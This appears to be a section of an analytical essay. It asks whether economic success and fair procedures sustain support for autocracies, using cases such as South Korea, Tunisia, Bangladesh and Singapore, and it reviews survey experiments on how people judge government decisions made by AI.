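The Asian Barometer Survey, which covered 14 countries in four rounds between 2001 and 2016, gives some evidence that success changes what people want. *The dictator's two dilemmas* (The Strategist, 2020), written by one of the survey's researchers, reports that in all but two of the countries, people who held traditional values, such as deference to authority and avoiding conflict, were more supportive of whatever regime they lived under. People who believed in free speech, independent courts and the separation of powers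 were more critical. These liberal values spread fastest in the autocracies that modernised fastest, especially among young, educated people in cities.

Liberal citizens of democracies are often dissatisfied too, but they don't want a different system. Liberal citizens of autocracies tend to prefer a government that follows the people's instructions to one that decides for them like a parent. The researcher concludes that the most effective authoritarian regimes are gradually bringing about their own downfall.

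That conclusion goes further than the survey, which shows what different people thought but can't show that those who prefer accountable government will do anything to get it. China modernised extremely fast, yet respondents there and in Vietnam still trusted, on average, between 4.4 and 5.3 of the six institutions in the survey, while people in Japan and Taiwan trusted between 2 and 2.6. Some Chinese respondents probably concealed their distrust, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

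### South Korea, 1987

South Korea fits Lipset's account better than most countries. By Przeworski and Limongi's figures, income per head, adjusted for prices, rose from $911 in 1961 to $5,080 in 1987, or almost 7 per cent a year. The economy was still booming when the protests came.

The president, Chun Doo-hwan, was a general who had seized power in 1979–80 and whose troops had killed many protesters in the city of Gwangju. He had promised to step down in February 1988, but an electoral college that favoured his party would choose his successor. In January 1987 police tortured a student, Park Jong-chul, to death and claimed he had collapsed when an officer banged on a desk. In April Chun ended talks on direct presidential elections, and in May Catholic priests revealed that the police had covered up who was responsible for Park's death.

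On 9 June a tear-gas canister fatally injured another student, Lee Han-yeol. The next day the ruling party nominated Chun's old friend Roh Tae-woo as its candidate, and protests broke out across the country. Office workers joined the students. Seoul was due to host the Olympics the following year, and the United States was urging Chun not to use the army. On 29 June Roh accepted direct elections.

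The protesters' central demand was a vote, which economic growth could not give them. Roh's party lost the power to choose a president without the voters, but many Koreans still seem to have valued the government's record. Roh won the presidency that December with just under 37 per cent of the vote, because two opposition leaders split 55 per cent between them.

### Insiders' gains and Tunisia

National income can rise while a ruler's relatives take much of the increase. Tunisia's income per head rose 32 per cent between 2005 and 2010, from $7,182 to $9,489, according to USSEE's *Growth of GDP and Discontent in Egypt and Tunisia*. The figures appear not to be adjusted for inflation, so the real gain was smaller. World Bank economists later found that about 220 firms tied to the family of President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali took roughly a fifth of all private-sector profits. Many operated in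 industries where regulations kept competitors out.

On 17 December 2010, in the poor inland town of Sidi Bouzid, an inspector confiscated the goods of a street vendor named Mohamed Bouazizi. Local officials would not hear his complaint, and he set himself on fire outside the governor's office. Protests spread from town to town, and police shot dozens of people. Bouazizi died on 4 January. On 13 January Ben Ali promised lower food prices and said he would not run again. He fled to Saudi Arabia the next day, after 23 years in power.

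Tunisians' opinion of their own lives had been falling for some time. Gallup asks people to rate their present life, and the life they expect in five years, from 0 to 10. According to the World Bank's *Did data miss Arab uprisings*, it counts people as thriving if they choose at least 7 for the present and at least 8 for the future. National Review reports that the share of Tunisians who were thriving fell from 24 per cent in 2008 to 14 per cent in 2010. Clifton and Morales, in *Egyptians', Tunisians' Well-Being Plummets Despite GDP Gains*, found that the share fell at similar rates among rich and poor. In Egypt, where protests forced out President Hosni Mubarak a month after Ben Ali fled, the share had fallen by 17 percentage points since 2005. Gallup interviewed between one and two thousand people in each country every year, too many for chance to explain falls of this size.

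National Review suggests rising expectations as one cause. That explanation doesn't fit the measure neatly, because people with high hopes for the next five years are more likely to count as thriving. Tunisians must have been judging their present lives more harshly, losing hope of better ones, or both.

Resentment of insiders fits the surveys at least as well. Gallup found that between 2009 and 2010 Tunisians rated the national economy much more highly, but became more pessimistic about employment and basic services and lost confidence that a business could succeed without heavy government interference. People who believe the economy is growing but see no benefit from it may well conclude that somebody else is getting the money. The Asian survey also fits this explanation. A family's own economic welfare had little effect on its support for the regime. Whether the government treated rich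 and poor equally mattered more, and whether it could fight corruption and enforce the law mattered more still.

### An insult in Bangladesh

Before it fell, Sheikh Hasina's government in Bangladesh reported that income per head had doubled since 2013. The UN human rights office's report *Human Rights Violations and Abuses related to the Protests* (2025) found that the gains had become increasingly unequal. Tycoons close to her Awami League party controlled banks and energy companies, and politically connected borrowers embezzled enough in loans to threaten the whole economy. Nearly 40 per cent of people aged 15 to 24 were not in work, education or training. Food and energy prices had also been rising since 2022, so results had already worsened for poorer families.

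Government jobs were highly sought after in these conditions. On 5 June 2024 the High Court restored a rule reserving 30 per cent of them for descendants of people who had fought for independence from Pakistan in 1971. Many beneficiaries came from privileged families with old ties to the Awami League. The government had tried to abolish the quota in 2018. When students protested again, some officials advised Hasina to settle quickly. She told officials privately that the students would learn they were protesting in vain.

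On 14 July she asked at a press conference whether the grandchildren of "razakars" should get the jobs instead. Razakars were people who collaborated with Pakistan's army in 1971, and the word is a grave insult in Bangladesh. That night students marched through Dhaka chanting that they were razakars, and later added that a dictator had said so. Hundreds of women at Dhaka University broke the locks on their dormitory to join them. Two days later at least six people died in the protests, and footage of one of them, Abu Sayed, being killed brought out many more students.

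The government sent in police and paramilitaries with military rifles, imposed a curfew and shut down the internet. On 21 July the Supreme Court cut the quota to 5 per cent, which gave the students most of what they had first asked for, but by then security forces had killed too many people for the concession to be enough. On 3 August junior army officers told their chief that they did not want to shoot at protesters. When crowds marched on Dhaka two days later, police killed many marchers, but soldiers and border guards largely let them pass. Hasina resigned and fled after 15 years in power, as Arab News' *UN estimates 1,400 killed in Bangladesh protests that toppled ex-PM Hasina* recounts.

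OHCHR estimates that as many as 1,400 people may have died between 1 July and 15 August, most of them shot by security forces. About one in eight was a child. The police reported that 44 officers also died, according to UN Geneva's *Bangladesh protests probe reveals top leaders led brutal repression* (2025).

An act like Hasina's remark or the torture of Park Jong-chul can give people who were angry separately a reason to show it at the same time, which can start the chain reaction that Kuran described. It can also change what the dispute is about. The students already thought the government had a bad jobs policy, but after 14 July they also thought it regarded them as traitors, a grievance that economic growth could not resolve.

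But brutality often keeps a government in power. In June 1989 the Chinese army killed hundreds of protesters in Beijing, possibly many more, and the Communist Party has governed ever since. An outrage seems to bring down a government only when many people already resent it and some soldiers or police hesitate to use force.

### How often growing autocracies fall

The fall of three governments doesn't prove that growth is dangerous, because corruption, brutality and disappointed hopes are also common under autocrats who stay in power.

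Przeworski and Limongi counted how often dictatorships became democracies in the year after the economy grew, and in the year after it did not. They covered 135 countries between 1950 and 1990, leaving out six that depended mainly on oil. The table groups their figures into three bands of income per head, in 1985 dollars.

| Income per head | After growth | After no growth |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 2 in 518 years (0.4%) | 4 in 397 years (1.0%) |
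| $1,001–4,000 | 18 in 856 years (2.1%) | 11 in 347 years (3.2%) |
| Above $4,000 | 8 in 203 years (3.9%) | 6 in 59 years (10.2%) |
| All | 28 in 1,577 years (1.8%) | 21 in 803 years (2.6%) |

A dictatorship with a growing economy had less than a 2 per cent chance of becoming a democracy in any one year. If that rate held, about one in six would do so within a decade. Dictatorships' economies grew in two years out of three, so more than half of transitions followed a year of growth. In every income band, transitions were less likely after growth, but there were so few that chance could explain much of the difference.

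These figures understate how often rulers lost power, because Przeworski and Limongi did not count one dictatorship replacing another. They treated Iran under the Shah and under the ayatollahs as a single dictatorship.

Richer dictatorships were also more likely to end, even while they were growing. Growth may therefore protect a ruler at first but make the country harder to rule twenty years later. Przeworski and Limongi doubted this because the risk seemed to fall again above $6,000 per person, Singapore and Malaysia grew rich under dictatorship without becoming democracies, and no level of income predicted when a dictatorship would end. They pointed out that a dictatorship with a 2 per cent chance of ending each year, for reasons unrelated to development, has about an even chance of lasting 34 years. Taiwan's dictatorship might therefore have ended in the 1990s even if the country had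 stayed poor.

Boix's *Democracy, Development and the International System* (2011) extended the period studied back to the early nineteenth century and found that higher income does make a transition to democracy more likely, though the effect is smaller in countries that are already rich.

All this evidence includes little about autocracies that produce good results for decades, the kind that most resembles the AI that supporters of a handover hope for. According to *What Makes Democracies Endure?*, only 4 of the 98 dictatorships that started with incomes below $2,000 reached $5,000.

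### Why the ruler's departure matters

Treisman (2014), in *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover*, reconciled the two sides. Using data from 1875 to 2004, he showed that faster growth helps dictators stay in office, while higher income leads to more democratic government mainly after the dictator has gone. His leading example is Spain, where income per head quadrupled between 1939 and 1975 under Francisco Franco, who remained a brutal despot. Within a few years of Franco's death, Spain was among the most democratic countries in the world.

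Treisman lists 21 dictators under whom income per head passed $6,000 in 1990 dollars. While they ruled, their countries became slightly less democratic on average. In the decade after they left, 16 of the 21 countries became more democratic. The whole group rose by an average of 8.1 points on the 21-point Polity scale, compared with 1.1 points for all non-democracies.

A wave of protest might both remove a dictator and bring in democracy, in which case his departure would not have caused the change. Treisman therefore looked separately at 100 cases in which a ruler died of natural causes, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with politics. In the ten years after these deaths, richer countries still liberalised more than poorer ones. In decades when no leader left, income made no difference.

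He thinks selection explains much of this. Some new rulers in developing autocracies are willing to reform, and they tend either to introduce democracy or to lose power quickly. The rulers who last are the best at preventing change. University graduates make up 58 per cent of autocratic leaders in their first year of office but only 36 per cent of those in their thirtieth. Prosperity can therefore weaken people's attachment to a regime for decades before any visible change. South Korea partly fits this pattern, because Chun was about to leave office and the dispute was over how to choose his successor.

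### An honest and competent AI

Of the four explanations, resentment of insiders depends most on human vice. An honest AI would have no relatives to enrich and would not lend a bank's money to friends. But the companies that owned the AI might profit enormously from its rule, and people who could not check its decisions might suspect favouritism even where there was none.

Under an AI government, outrage at a single act would be rarer but would not disappear. An honest AI would not torture students or call them traitors. But Bouazizi's protest began after an inspector enforced street-trading rules and officials would not listen to him, and an AI government would enforce such rules constantly. If it made 50 million decisions a day and only one in a million was a serious injustice, it would still commit about 18,000 a year, and any of them could become famous.

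Expectations can rise without corruption, and a very capable ruler might raise them faster than a mediocre one. If Tocqueville was right that people tolerate what seems inevitable, then once an AI had cured most cancers, people would think it had chosen not to cure the rest. An honest AI could at least warn people about what it could not do, whereas most autocrats have a motive to promise too much.

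The wish for a say would be the hardest to satisfy with good results. South Koreans did not have to think their government incompetent to want to elect it, and if the Asian evidence is a guide, an AI that made people richer and better educated would lead more of them to want a say. But it might also make them easier to ignore, because an economy run by AI might not need workers' cooperation. In the explanation that Przeworski and Limongi describe, a modern economy's need for that cooperation is part of why dictatorships give way.

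An AI ruler would not die of old age. If each new version inherited the same powers and aims, there would be no equivalent of Franco's death, the kind of opportunity that has usually been needed for higher income to lead to political change. People could become steadily less willing to accept the AI's rule without ever getting that opportunity.

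## How fair procedures and a say keep support through bad results

The Asian financial crisis brought down a regime in Indonesia but only a governing party in South Korea, where voters could elect the opposition. Having a say like this may help people put up with bad results. Fair procedures may help too, as when someone who loses a court case accepts the verdict because the judge listened and applied the same rules to both sides. Even a very competent ruler eventually fails at something, so it matters how much support fair procedures and a say can preserve, and researchers disagree about how much that is.

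### Tyler's claim

The psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people accept decisions largely because of how authorities make them. The idea comes from John Thibaut and Laurens Walker's research on legal disputes, published in 1975. Researchers have since interviewed many people who had dealt with police officers, judges or managers, and generally found that those who thought the procedure was fair were more willing to accept the decision.

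This evidence may not be a reliable guide to how people react to governments, because most citizens never meet the politicians who decide their taxes. The interviews also recorded what people thought of the procedure, and losing may have made a fair procedure seem unfair to them.

Tyler's 1994 article *Governing amid Diversity* addressed both problems with two telephone experiments about the US Congress, each with 502 people in the San Francisco area. In one, respondents imagined a congressional committee considering federal aid to hospitals that allow abortions. Some heard that its members represented all points of view, others that most were on one side. The committee either held open hearings or met behind closed doors, and it recommended either continuing or ending the aid. The other experiment described a similar committee considering job training for black Americans.

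In both experiments, a balanced committee and open hearings made people more willing to vote for a candidate who supported the committee's decision. But agreeing with the decision mattered more. By Tyler's figures, in the abortion experiment agreement explained about five times as much of the variation in answers as the two procedural features combined, and in the training experiment about twice as much. Tyler warned against exaggerating the effect of procedure.

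Tyler's best evidence for the importance of procedure comes from asking the people in the job-training experiment about the real Congress. Those who thought Congress honest, even-handed and well informed felt more obliged to obey federal law. Those who thought its decisions favoured people like them viewed Congress more warmly but felt almost no more obliged to obey. These answers can't show what caused what, because people who already respect Congress may be more likely to call it even-handed. People who believed that ordinary citizens have a say in Congress did not support it more or feel more obliged to obey once Tyler had allowed for their other judgements.

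A similar dispute concerns the Supreme Court. James Gibson asked Americans whether they would try to stop a march by a group they disliked, then asked again after telling them the Court had allowed it. He concluded that opinions about the Court's fairness did not affect whether people accepted the ruling. Tyler and Rasinski reanalysed his data in *Procedural Justice, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Acceptance of Unpopular U.S. Supreme Court Decisions* and argued that fairness works indirectly, by strengthening the belief that the Court has the right to decide. According to Tyler, both sides agreed that none of the factors in Gibson's data explained much.

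### The Swedish experiments

The political scientist Peter Esaiasson and his colleagues in Sweden ran a broader test of 27 experiments. In nine of them, they gave school classes real money, about $290 on average, to either donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. The other 18 used imaginary decisions, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools. The researchers varied who decided (everyone in a direct vote, elected representatives or experts) or how they decided, for example with or without a discussion beforehand. They then asked people how fair the procedure was and how willing they were to accept the decision.

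Getting the preferred outcome typically increased acceptance about twice as much as a better procedure did. Even this overstates what better procedures can usually achieve, because the most effective one was a direct vote, which governments can seldom hold. Whether experts or elected representatives decided rarely affected acceptance. Another experiment tested how 1,001 Swedish adults responded to a decision on whether their municipality should ban begging. A referendum did not clearly increase acceptance compared with a council decision.

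The experiments also help explain why interview studies find such a strong link between fairness and acceptance. People who thought a procedure was fair were more willing to accept the decision. But in 25 of the 27 experiments, people who got the decision they wanted also rated the procedure as fairer, so part of the apparent effect of fairness was due to the favorable outcome.

Other experiments had similar results. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports two experiments in which members of the general population found decisions much more acceptable when the outcome went their way. In separate work, Esaiasson and his co-authors found that politicians gained more by listening and explaining than by following majority opinion. This held only if people believed that the politicians had paid attention, which people who had lost on the policy found hard to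 believe.

### Reconciling the findings

Magalhães and Abril, in *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness, and political support*, used the Swedish design but asked about the people in charge instead of the decision. Before Portugal's 2017 local elections, they asked 939 people to imagine that their mayor had to choose between restoring old municipal buildings and making public buildings accessible to disabled people. The mayor always chose accessibility, so people who preferred restoration didn't get the outcome they wanted.

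The researchers varied one of three features of the procedure: whether the mayor let citizens speak at a public meeting or decided in a closed one, whether the mayor consulted independent experts or only allies from the same party, or whether the mayor published the documents before the decision or only afterwards and on request. The table compares the effect of the fairer version with the effect of getting the preferred outcome, on a standardised scale where a larger number means a stronger effect.

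| What varied | Satisfaction with the council: fairer procedure | Satisfaction with the council: preferred outcome | Voting for the mayor: fairer procedure | Voting for the mayor: preferred outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chance to speak | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Independent advice | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Open documents | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.21 |

Each total combines a direct and an indirect effect. A chance to speak raised perceived fairness by 0.42, and perceived fairness raised satisfaction by 0.58, so the indirect effect was 0.42 × 0.58, or about 0.24. Adding the direct effect of 0.18 gives a total of 0.42. Getting the preferred outcome had a direct effect of 0.14 and an indirect effect of 0.06, because it barely changed how fair people thought the procedure was.

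The simplest explanation that fits both this and the Swedish results is that people can resent a decision and still respect whoever made it. Tyler's experiments complicate that explanation, because the outcome still mattered more when he asked about voting for a politician. But he identified the politician only as a supporter of the decision, so his question was partly about the policy.

The experiments also differed in what people stood to lose. Both Portuguese options were good causes, and someone who wanted the town hall restored loses little when the council builds ramps instead. Abortion and begging arouse much stronger feelings. Magalhães and Abril also compared open procedures with secretive or partisan ones, whereas many of the Swedish experiments compared procedures that democracies already use and most people find acceptable.

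Fair procedure therefore seems to protect a ruler's standing best when the loss is bearable and the alternative is plainly unfair. It seems much less able to reconcile people to losing something they care about deeply. The psychologist Robert MacCoun warned that people's liking for fair procedures also leaves them open to manipulation, since an authority can hold a hearing and ignore what it hears. An AI could hear out every citizen at almost no cost, whether or not this ever changed a decision.

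### Fairness and the economy

A recession is a harsher test than a disputed building project. Magalhães and Aguiar-Conraria (2018), in *Procedural Fairness, the Economy, and Support for Political Authorities*, asked whether fair government makes public support less dependent on the economy. The idea can be written as an equation for a government's approval, A:

A = a + bE + cF − dEF

Here E is how well people think the economy is doing, F is how fair they think the government is, and the other letters are fixed numbers. A one-point rise in E changes approval by b − dF. If d is positive, people's view of the economy affects their approval less when they think the government is fairer.

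Suppose, using invented numbers, that b is 6, d is 0.5 and fairness runs from 0 to 10. When opinion of the economy falls by three points, a government that scores 2 for fairness loses 15 points of approval, while one that scores 10 loses only 3. When opinion of the economy rises by three points, the fairer government also gains only 3, so fairness steadies support by reducing gains as well as losses.

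Magalhães and Aguiar-Conraria found this pattern in people's approval of governments. They found it again when they compared economic performance with governing parties' votes, using the impartiality of government as their measure of fairness. In an earlier working paper, *Procedural fairness and economic voting* (2017), they proposed this pattern as an explanation of why the economy sways some elections much more than others. The comparison between countries is the weaker evidence, because countries with impartial governments are often rich and have generous unemployment benefits, which also soften the effects of a recession.

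### Satisfaction with democracy and support for it

Voters may forgive a government but lose faith in democracy, or blame the government but keep that faith. In *Effective Government and Evaluations of Democracy*, Claassen and Magalhães (2021) studied 91 countries that had been at least somewhat democratic, using data from 1988 to 2018. They separated satisfaction with how democracy works, which is close to Easton's specific support, from support for democracy over its alternatives, which is close to diffuse support. They compared each country with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries such as Denmark and Brazil could not produce the results.

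Faster economic growth raised satisfaction with democracy but not support for it. When Claassen and Magalhães simulated a 5-percentage-point rise in growth, satisfaction peaked after 13 years at a tenth of a standard deviation above its starting point. Support did not rise significantly at any point. Perceived corruption lowered satisfaction but not support, and the quality of healthcare had no clear effect on either.

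Violent crime was the exception. A large rise in killings lowered satisfaction by 0.13 of a standard deviation after just over a decade, and that dissatisfaction then reduced support for democracy. Claassen and Magalhães point out that democracy has eroded in several very violent countries, including Brazil, the Philippines and Venezuela. Bukele's popularity in El Salvador fits this pattern.

Acemoglu and colleagues found that people come to support democracy by living through its successful years. They counted years of experience over whole lifetimes, while Claassen and Magalhães tracked yearly changes in national opinion, so the two sets of results may be compatible even though they seem to conflict. If support forms over decades of good years, one bad year may weaken it only slightly.

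Being able to change the government may be one reason for this resilience. Huhe and Tang (2016), in *Contingent Instrumental and Intrinsic Support*, argue that voters in a democracy can blame a recession on the governing party, whereas people in an autocracy can hardly tell the ruler from the system. Using surveys from 13 Asian countries and territories between 2005 and 2008, they found that people whose families had become better off supported their political system more everywhere, but the link was about a third weaker in democracies.

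That difference is modest, and Huhe and Tang measured the economy by asking people how their families' fortunes had changed. According to The Strategist, later surveys in the region found that people tend to credit or blame themselves for those fortunes, but hold the regime responsible for the national economy. The measure may therefore miss much of the economy's effect on support.

### Prosperity and fairness in Asian autocracies

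Autocrats can try to keep support through bad results without giving up power. Chang, Chu and Welsh (2013), in *Southeast Asia*, found that most governments in the region drew support from a reputation for effectiveness and integrity, and that delivering prosperity was not enough. Governments also had to control corruption, respect the law, treat citizens equally, expand public services and respond to people's needs. *Quality of governance and regime support* similarly found that government according to law was a major source of support in both democracies and autocracies in East Asia.

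Most of these requirements concern how a government behaves, not who chose it. In principle, an unelected ruler or an AI could meet them all. This is encouraging for supporters of a handover, and some autocracies already do well on measures of support. *The Puzzle of Authoritarian Legitimacy* (2020) reports that in 14 Asian countries surveyed between 2010 and 2016, diffuse support was higher under authoritarian regimes than under democratic ones.

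That finding challenges the view that only a say in government creates lasting attachment. But performance, propaganda, nationalism and culture all affect the answers, and some respondents may hide their opposition. The surveys were also taken while the economies of several of these autocracies, including China, were growing fast, so they can't test whether attachment there would survive bad years.

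Inkinen and Thyen propose in *Popular Support for Authoritarian Rule* that elections can also help an autocrat keep support despite poor economic performance, but only if voters have a range of candidates and parties and so feel that they chose their representatives. On this view, Suharto's two compliant opposition parties were of little use to him in 1998. Voters in Singapore have much more choice, though the contest is far from equal.

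### Singapore

Singapore is the strongest evidence that good results can keep a ruling party in power for generations. The People's Action Party (PAP) has governed there since 1959. Income per head rose from about $500 at independence in 1965 to about $90,000 in 2024, without adjusting for inflation. Most families own a flat that the state built, and crime is rare.

Park and Chang class Singapore as a pseudodemocracy, a country where several parties compete but the competition is controlled or uneven. Many Singaporeans nevertheless tell interviewers that it is a democracy. They vote by secret ballot, so election results are better evidence of what they want than opinion polls are in China. The table shows the PAP's share of the vote in the seats that other parties contested.

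| Election | PAP vote (%) | Elected seats won by PAP | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 75.3 | 82 of 84 | Shrank by about 1% that year |
| 2011 | 60.1 | 81 of 87 | Had grown by over 14% in 2010 |
| 2015 | 69.9 | 83 of 89 | Growing by about 3% a year |
| 2020 | 61.2 | 83 of 93 | Shrank by about 4% that year |
| 2025 | 65.6 | 87 of 97 | Had grown by about 4% in 2024 |

Support for the PAP did not follow growth from one election to the next. Its worst result since independence, in 2011, came just after one of the fastest years of growth in the country's history, and its best result in the table came during a recession. Five elections can't establish a pattern, and frightened voters may prefer a government they know. But if Singaporeans were simply rewarding growth, the PAP should have done very well in 2011.

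Voters in Singapore's 2011 election complained about expensive flats, crowded trains, immigration and ministers' very high pay. The prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, apologised for mistakes during the campaign. Afterwards his government built more flats, tightened the rules on foreign workers and cut his salary by more than a third. The ruling party recovered in 2015, although the death that March of Lee Kuan Yew, the country's founding prime minister, and the celebrations of 50 years of independence probably helped too. The 2011 election had shown the government what was wrong and given it a reason to act.

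Clean administration is harder to separate from results, because it helped produce them. Foreign companies invested in Singapore partly because officials did not demand bribes and courts enforced contracts. Clean administration probably also affects how people regard the government. In 2024 a court sent a former transport minister, S. Iswaran, to prison for a year for accepting gifts from businessmen and obstructing justice.

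The PAP's opponents have had less reason to trust the same courts. PAP leaders won defamation suits against opposition politicians, including J. B. Jeyaretnam, who lost his seat in parliament in 2001 because he was bankrupt. The prime minister appoints the committee of officials that redraws constituencies, often shortly before an election. Many voters choose between teams of candidates, which small parties struggle to assemble. In 2025 the PAP won nine-tenths of the seats with less than two-thirds of the vote.

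Voters also had little prospect of changing the government. The Workers' Party, the largest opposition party, stood for only 26 of the 97 seats in 2025 and campaigned to provide a check on the PAP, not to replace it. Some PAP voters would probably still choose it in a fairer contest, and others may have seen no other party ready to govern. The results can't show how many belong to each group.

Huhe and Tang argue that support for the regimes in Singapore, China and Vietnam is fragile because it depends heavily on the economy. Singapore's record gives some reason to doubt this, since the PAP has survived recessions in 1985, 1998, 2001 and 2020. But all four recessions were short, and in 2020 the government could draw on large reserves to protect jobs. Singapore has never had a long period of failure under the PAP, so nobody knows whether the party's support would outlast one.

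## How people judge decisions made by AI

No AI has governed a country, so researchers can't study an election record like Singapore's. Instead, they have described AI decisions to people and asked for their opinions. These experiments can test whether people are more willing to accept AI when told that it does a job better. The results so far suggest that people trust AI somewhat more when it performs well, but that they also feel less in control.

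### Better service, less control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested this on 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. They drew on principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when someone delegates work to an agent they can't fully supervise. Based on this theory, they expected three problems with delegating government work to AI. People may be unable to tell how the AI reaches its decisions, challenge those decisions, or manage without the AI.

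Each respondent read three short descriptions of how their government might work. One was about tax returns, one about welfare claims and one about judging the risk of releasing someone on bail. For each subject, the researchers picked one of five versions at random:

- **Officials only.** Officials do most of the work by hand. It is slow, and they sometimes make mistakes.
- **AI with benefits.** AI does the work faster and more cheaply. It often approves simple welfare claims within 24 hours, for example, while officials often take four to six weeks.
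- **Benefits and dependency.** The AI brings the same benefits, but the tax office has laid off so many auditors that nobody can find the cause of an error, and a return to human checks is hardly possible.
- **Benefits without a real appeal.** Overworked officials sign most of the AI's tax assessments without reviewing them. The AI also handles objections, and a taxpayer has to go to court to get a human review.
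- **Benefits without an explanation.** The manufacturer refuses to disclose the AI's rules, and critics suspect that it favours wealthy taxpayers.

Respondents then said how much they agreed with two statements about trusting the government and two about losing control. One of the statements about control was "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control". The table gives the average scores. The control scale runs from 1 to 7, and a higher score means a stronger feeling of lost control.

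| Version | Trust in government | Feeling of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials only | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | about 4.50 |
| Benefits and dependency | below 3.21 | 5.43 |
| Benefits without a real appeal | below 3.21 | 5.36 |
| Benefits without an explanation | below 3.21 | 5.43 |

Describing AI as efficient raised trust in government by half a point but also made people feel less in control. Both effects appeared for tax, welfare and bail. When the description listed the benefits and then warned about any of the three problems, the warning more than cancelled the gain in trust. The warnings also increased the feeling of lost control more than three times as much as the description of efficient AI did on its own.

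The researchers also asked whether the state should use more AI, less AI or about the same amount. After the officials-only version, 45.4 per cent wanted more, compared with 23 per cent after the version with benefits. (The paper also gives 45.4 per cent as the share of people who felt a lack of control after the officials-only version, so one of the figures may be a misprint.) People who had just read about a state that used AI for every tax return may have thought it was using enough already, so the drop doesn't mean that they disliked the efficient AI. Wuttke and colleagues interpret the result in roughly this way. The warnings had a clearer effect, since between 65.6 and 70.5 per cent of the people who read one wanted less AI.

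### Speed and AI changed together

In this experiment the officials were slow and the AI was fast. No participants read about fast officials or a slow AI, so the experiment can't show how much of the 0.5-point rise in trust came from faster service. Trust would rise by that amount if speed added 0.7 points and the use of AI took away 0.2, which would mean people put up with AI to get quicker refunds. It would also rise by that amount if speed added 0.3 points and the use of AI added 0.2, which would mean people preferred AI.

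The use of AI is a more plausible cause of the loss of felt control than the quicker refund, which is unlikely to make anyone feel powerless. Yet a taxpayer has no more control over an official who checks for misplaced decimal points than over a program that does. Wuttke and colleagues suggest that people find AI impersonal and alien. People may also feel that they could reason with an official if something went wrong.

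Some of the wording probably made the effects larger. One of the two statements about trust was that the government makes quick and good decisions, which is close to what people had just read in the version with benefits. The warnings were also dramatic, and milder ones might have had smaller effects. The tax version without a real appeal described an "anonymous machine" making the important decisions, and the survey that followed included a question about "anonymous forces". But when the researchers tested the descriptions on another 301 people, the warnings did change the beliefs they were meant to change. For example, people who read that AI decisions were hard to contest were less confident that they could challenge unfair treatment by the state.

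Some of the problems that people warn about have already occurred. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) describes how Dutch authorities used software to screen claims for social aid and had to remove it because it discriminated against some claimants. A wider scandal over wrongful accusations of benefit fraud led the Dutch cabinet to resign in January 2021.

The results also suggest that people don't think of the dangers unprompted. Those who read only about the benefits felt slightly less in control, while those who also read that the state could no longer manage without AI felt much less in control. A government that advertised its AI's speed but didn't mention that it had dismissed its auditors could therefore win trust that people would withdraw if they knew more, and such trust would not amount to consent.

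### The same budget from three decision-makers

An older experiment kept the results the same and changed only who decided. In April 2019, Starke and Lünich showed 572 members of a German online panel a description of how the European Union sets its annual budget, with a pie chart of the spending (*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, 2020). One group read that EU politicians decided the budget, another that an AI system decided it alone, and a third that the AI proposed a budget and the politicians passed it.

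Starke and Lünich expected people to think that politicians deciding alone gave citizens the most say but produced the worst results. They expected politicians and AI deciding together to score best on results, and AI alone to come second. They were right about citizens' say, but politicians alone did not score worst on results. Respondents rated how well the budget would achieve goals such as better transport links and environmental protection on a scale from 1 to 5. The politicians' budget scored 3.37, the joint one 3.29 and the AI's 3.15, although all three budgets were identical. The AI also scored lowest on the fairness of the process and on whether people accepted the decision.

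People objected mainly to AI deciding alone, and were much more comfortable with AI that made proposals to politicians. They thought this arrangement gave citizens less say than the existing one, but they rated its process and results about the same.

If people think less of a budget because an AI wrote it, as the experiment suggests, an AI government might have to do better than a human one to get the same credit. But the differences were small, and the respondents saw only a plan, not results such as new railways or cleaner rivers. The experiment therefore shows what people expected of AI in 2019, but it can't show how they would react to a good record. The respondents were also volunteers, most of them had higher education, and they answered more than three years before ChatGPT came out.

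In other studies from the same period, however, which Starke and Lünich cite, people thought algorithms shared things out more fairly than humans did, especially when the stakes were high. In another study they cite, people found humans fairer and more trustworthy for work that calls for human skills. The German respondents may have been less favourable to AI than the British ones partly because setting a budget calls for more human judgement than spotting a misplaced decimal point.

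Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman came closer to separating the effects of outcomes and procedures in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*. They described imaginary decisions by companies, varying the outcome and the safeguards independently. People thought a decision was more legitimate when the outcome was good. When the outcome was bad, an appeal process made the decision seem more legitimate, but notices and impact assessments generally did not. Neither a good outcome nor an appeal process could make up for basing a decision on something arbitrary or morally dubious, such as the day of the week or race. People may expect more of a government than of a company, because they can usually take their business elsewhere if a company treats them badly.

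### Polls about giving AI political power

These experiments mostly concern particular decisions, but a few polls have asked about giving AI broader authority. Starke and Lünich cite a 2019 survey by the Center for the Governance of Change, a research centre at IE University in Spain, in which 25 per cent of Europeans were at least somewhat in favour of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country.

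Two years later the centre asked people in 11 countries about reducing the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI. In Europe 51 per cent were in favour, with clear majorities in Spain and Italy, but 69 per cent of British respondents were against. In the United States 60 per cent were against, and in China 75 per cent were in favour.

The questions were different, so support didn't necessarily double in two years. The later question combined AI with having fewer politicians, which many people would like anyway. An AI with some of the seats in a parliament could also be outvoted, so answering yes doesn't mean supporting an AI that nobody can overrule. The Chinese result is hard to compare with the others because China has no competitive national elections, so its citizens would give up much less by replacing their legislators than Spaniards would.

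Still, the polls suggest that many people who are fed up with their politicians would consider something milder than a permanent handover to AI. Williams called handover extremely unpopular with the general public, and that may be true of a permanent one. The pollsters did not say in any of their questions what would happen if voters later changed their minds.

### Albania's AI minister

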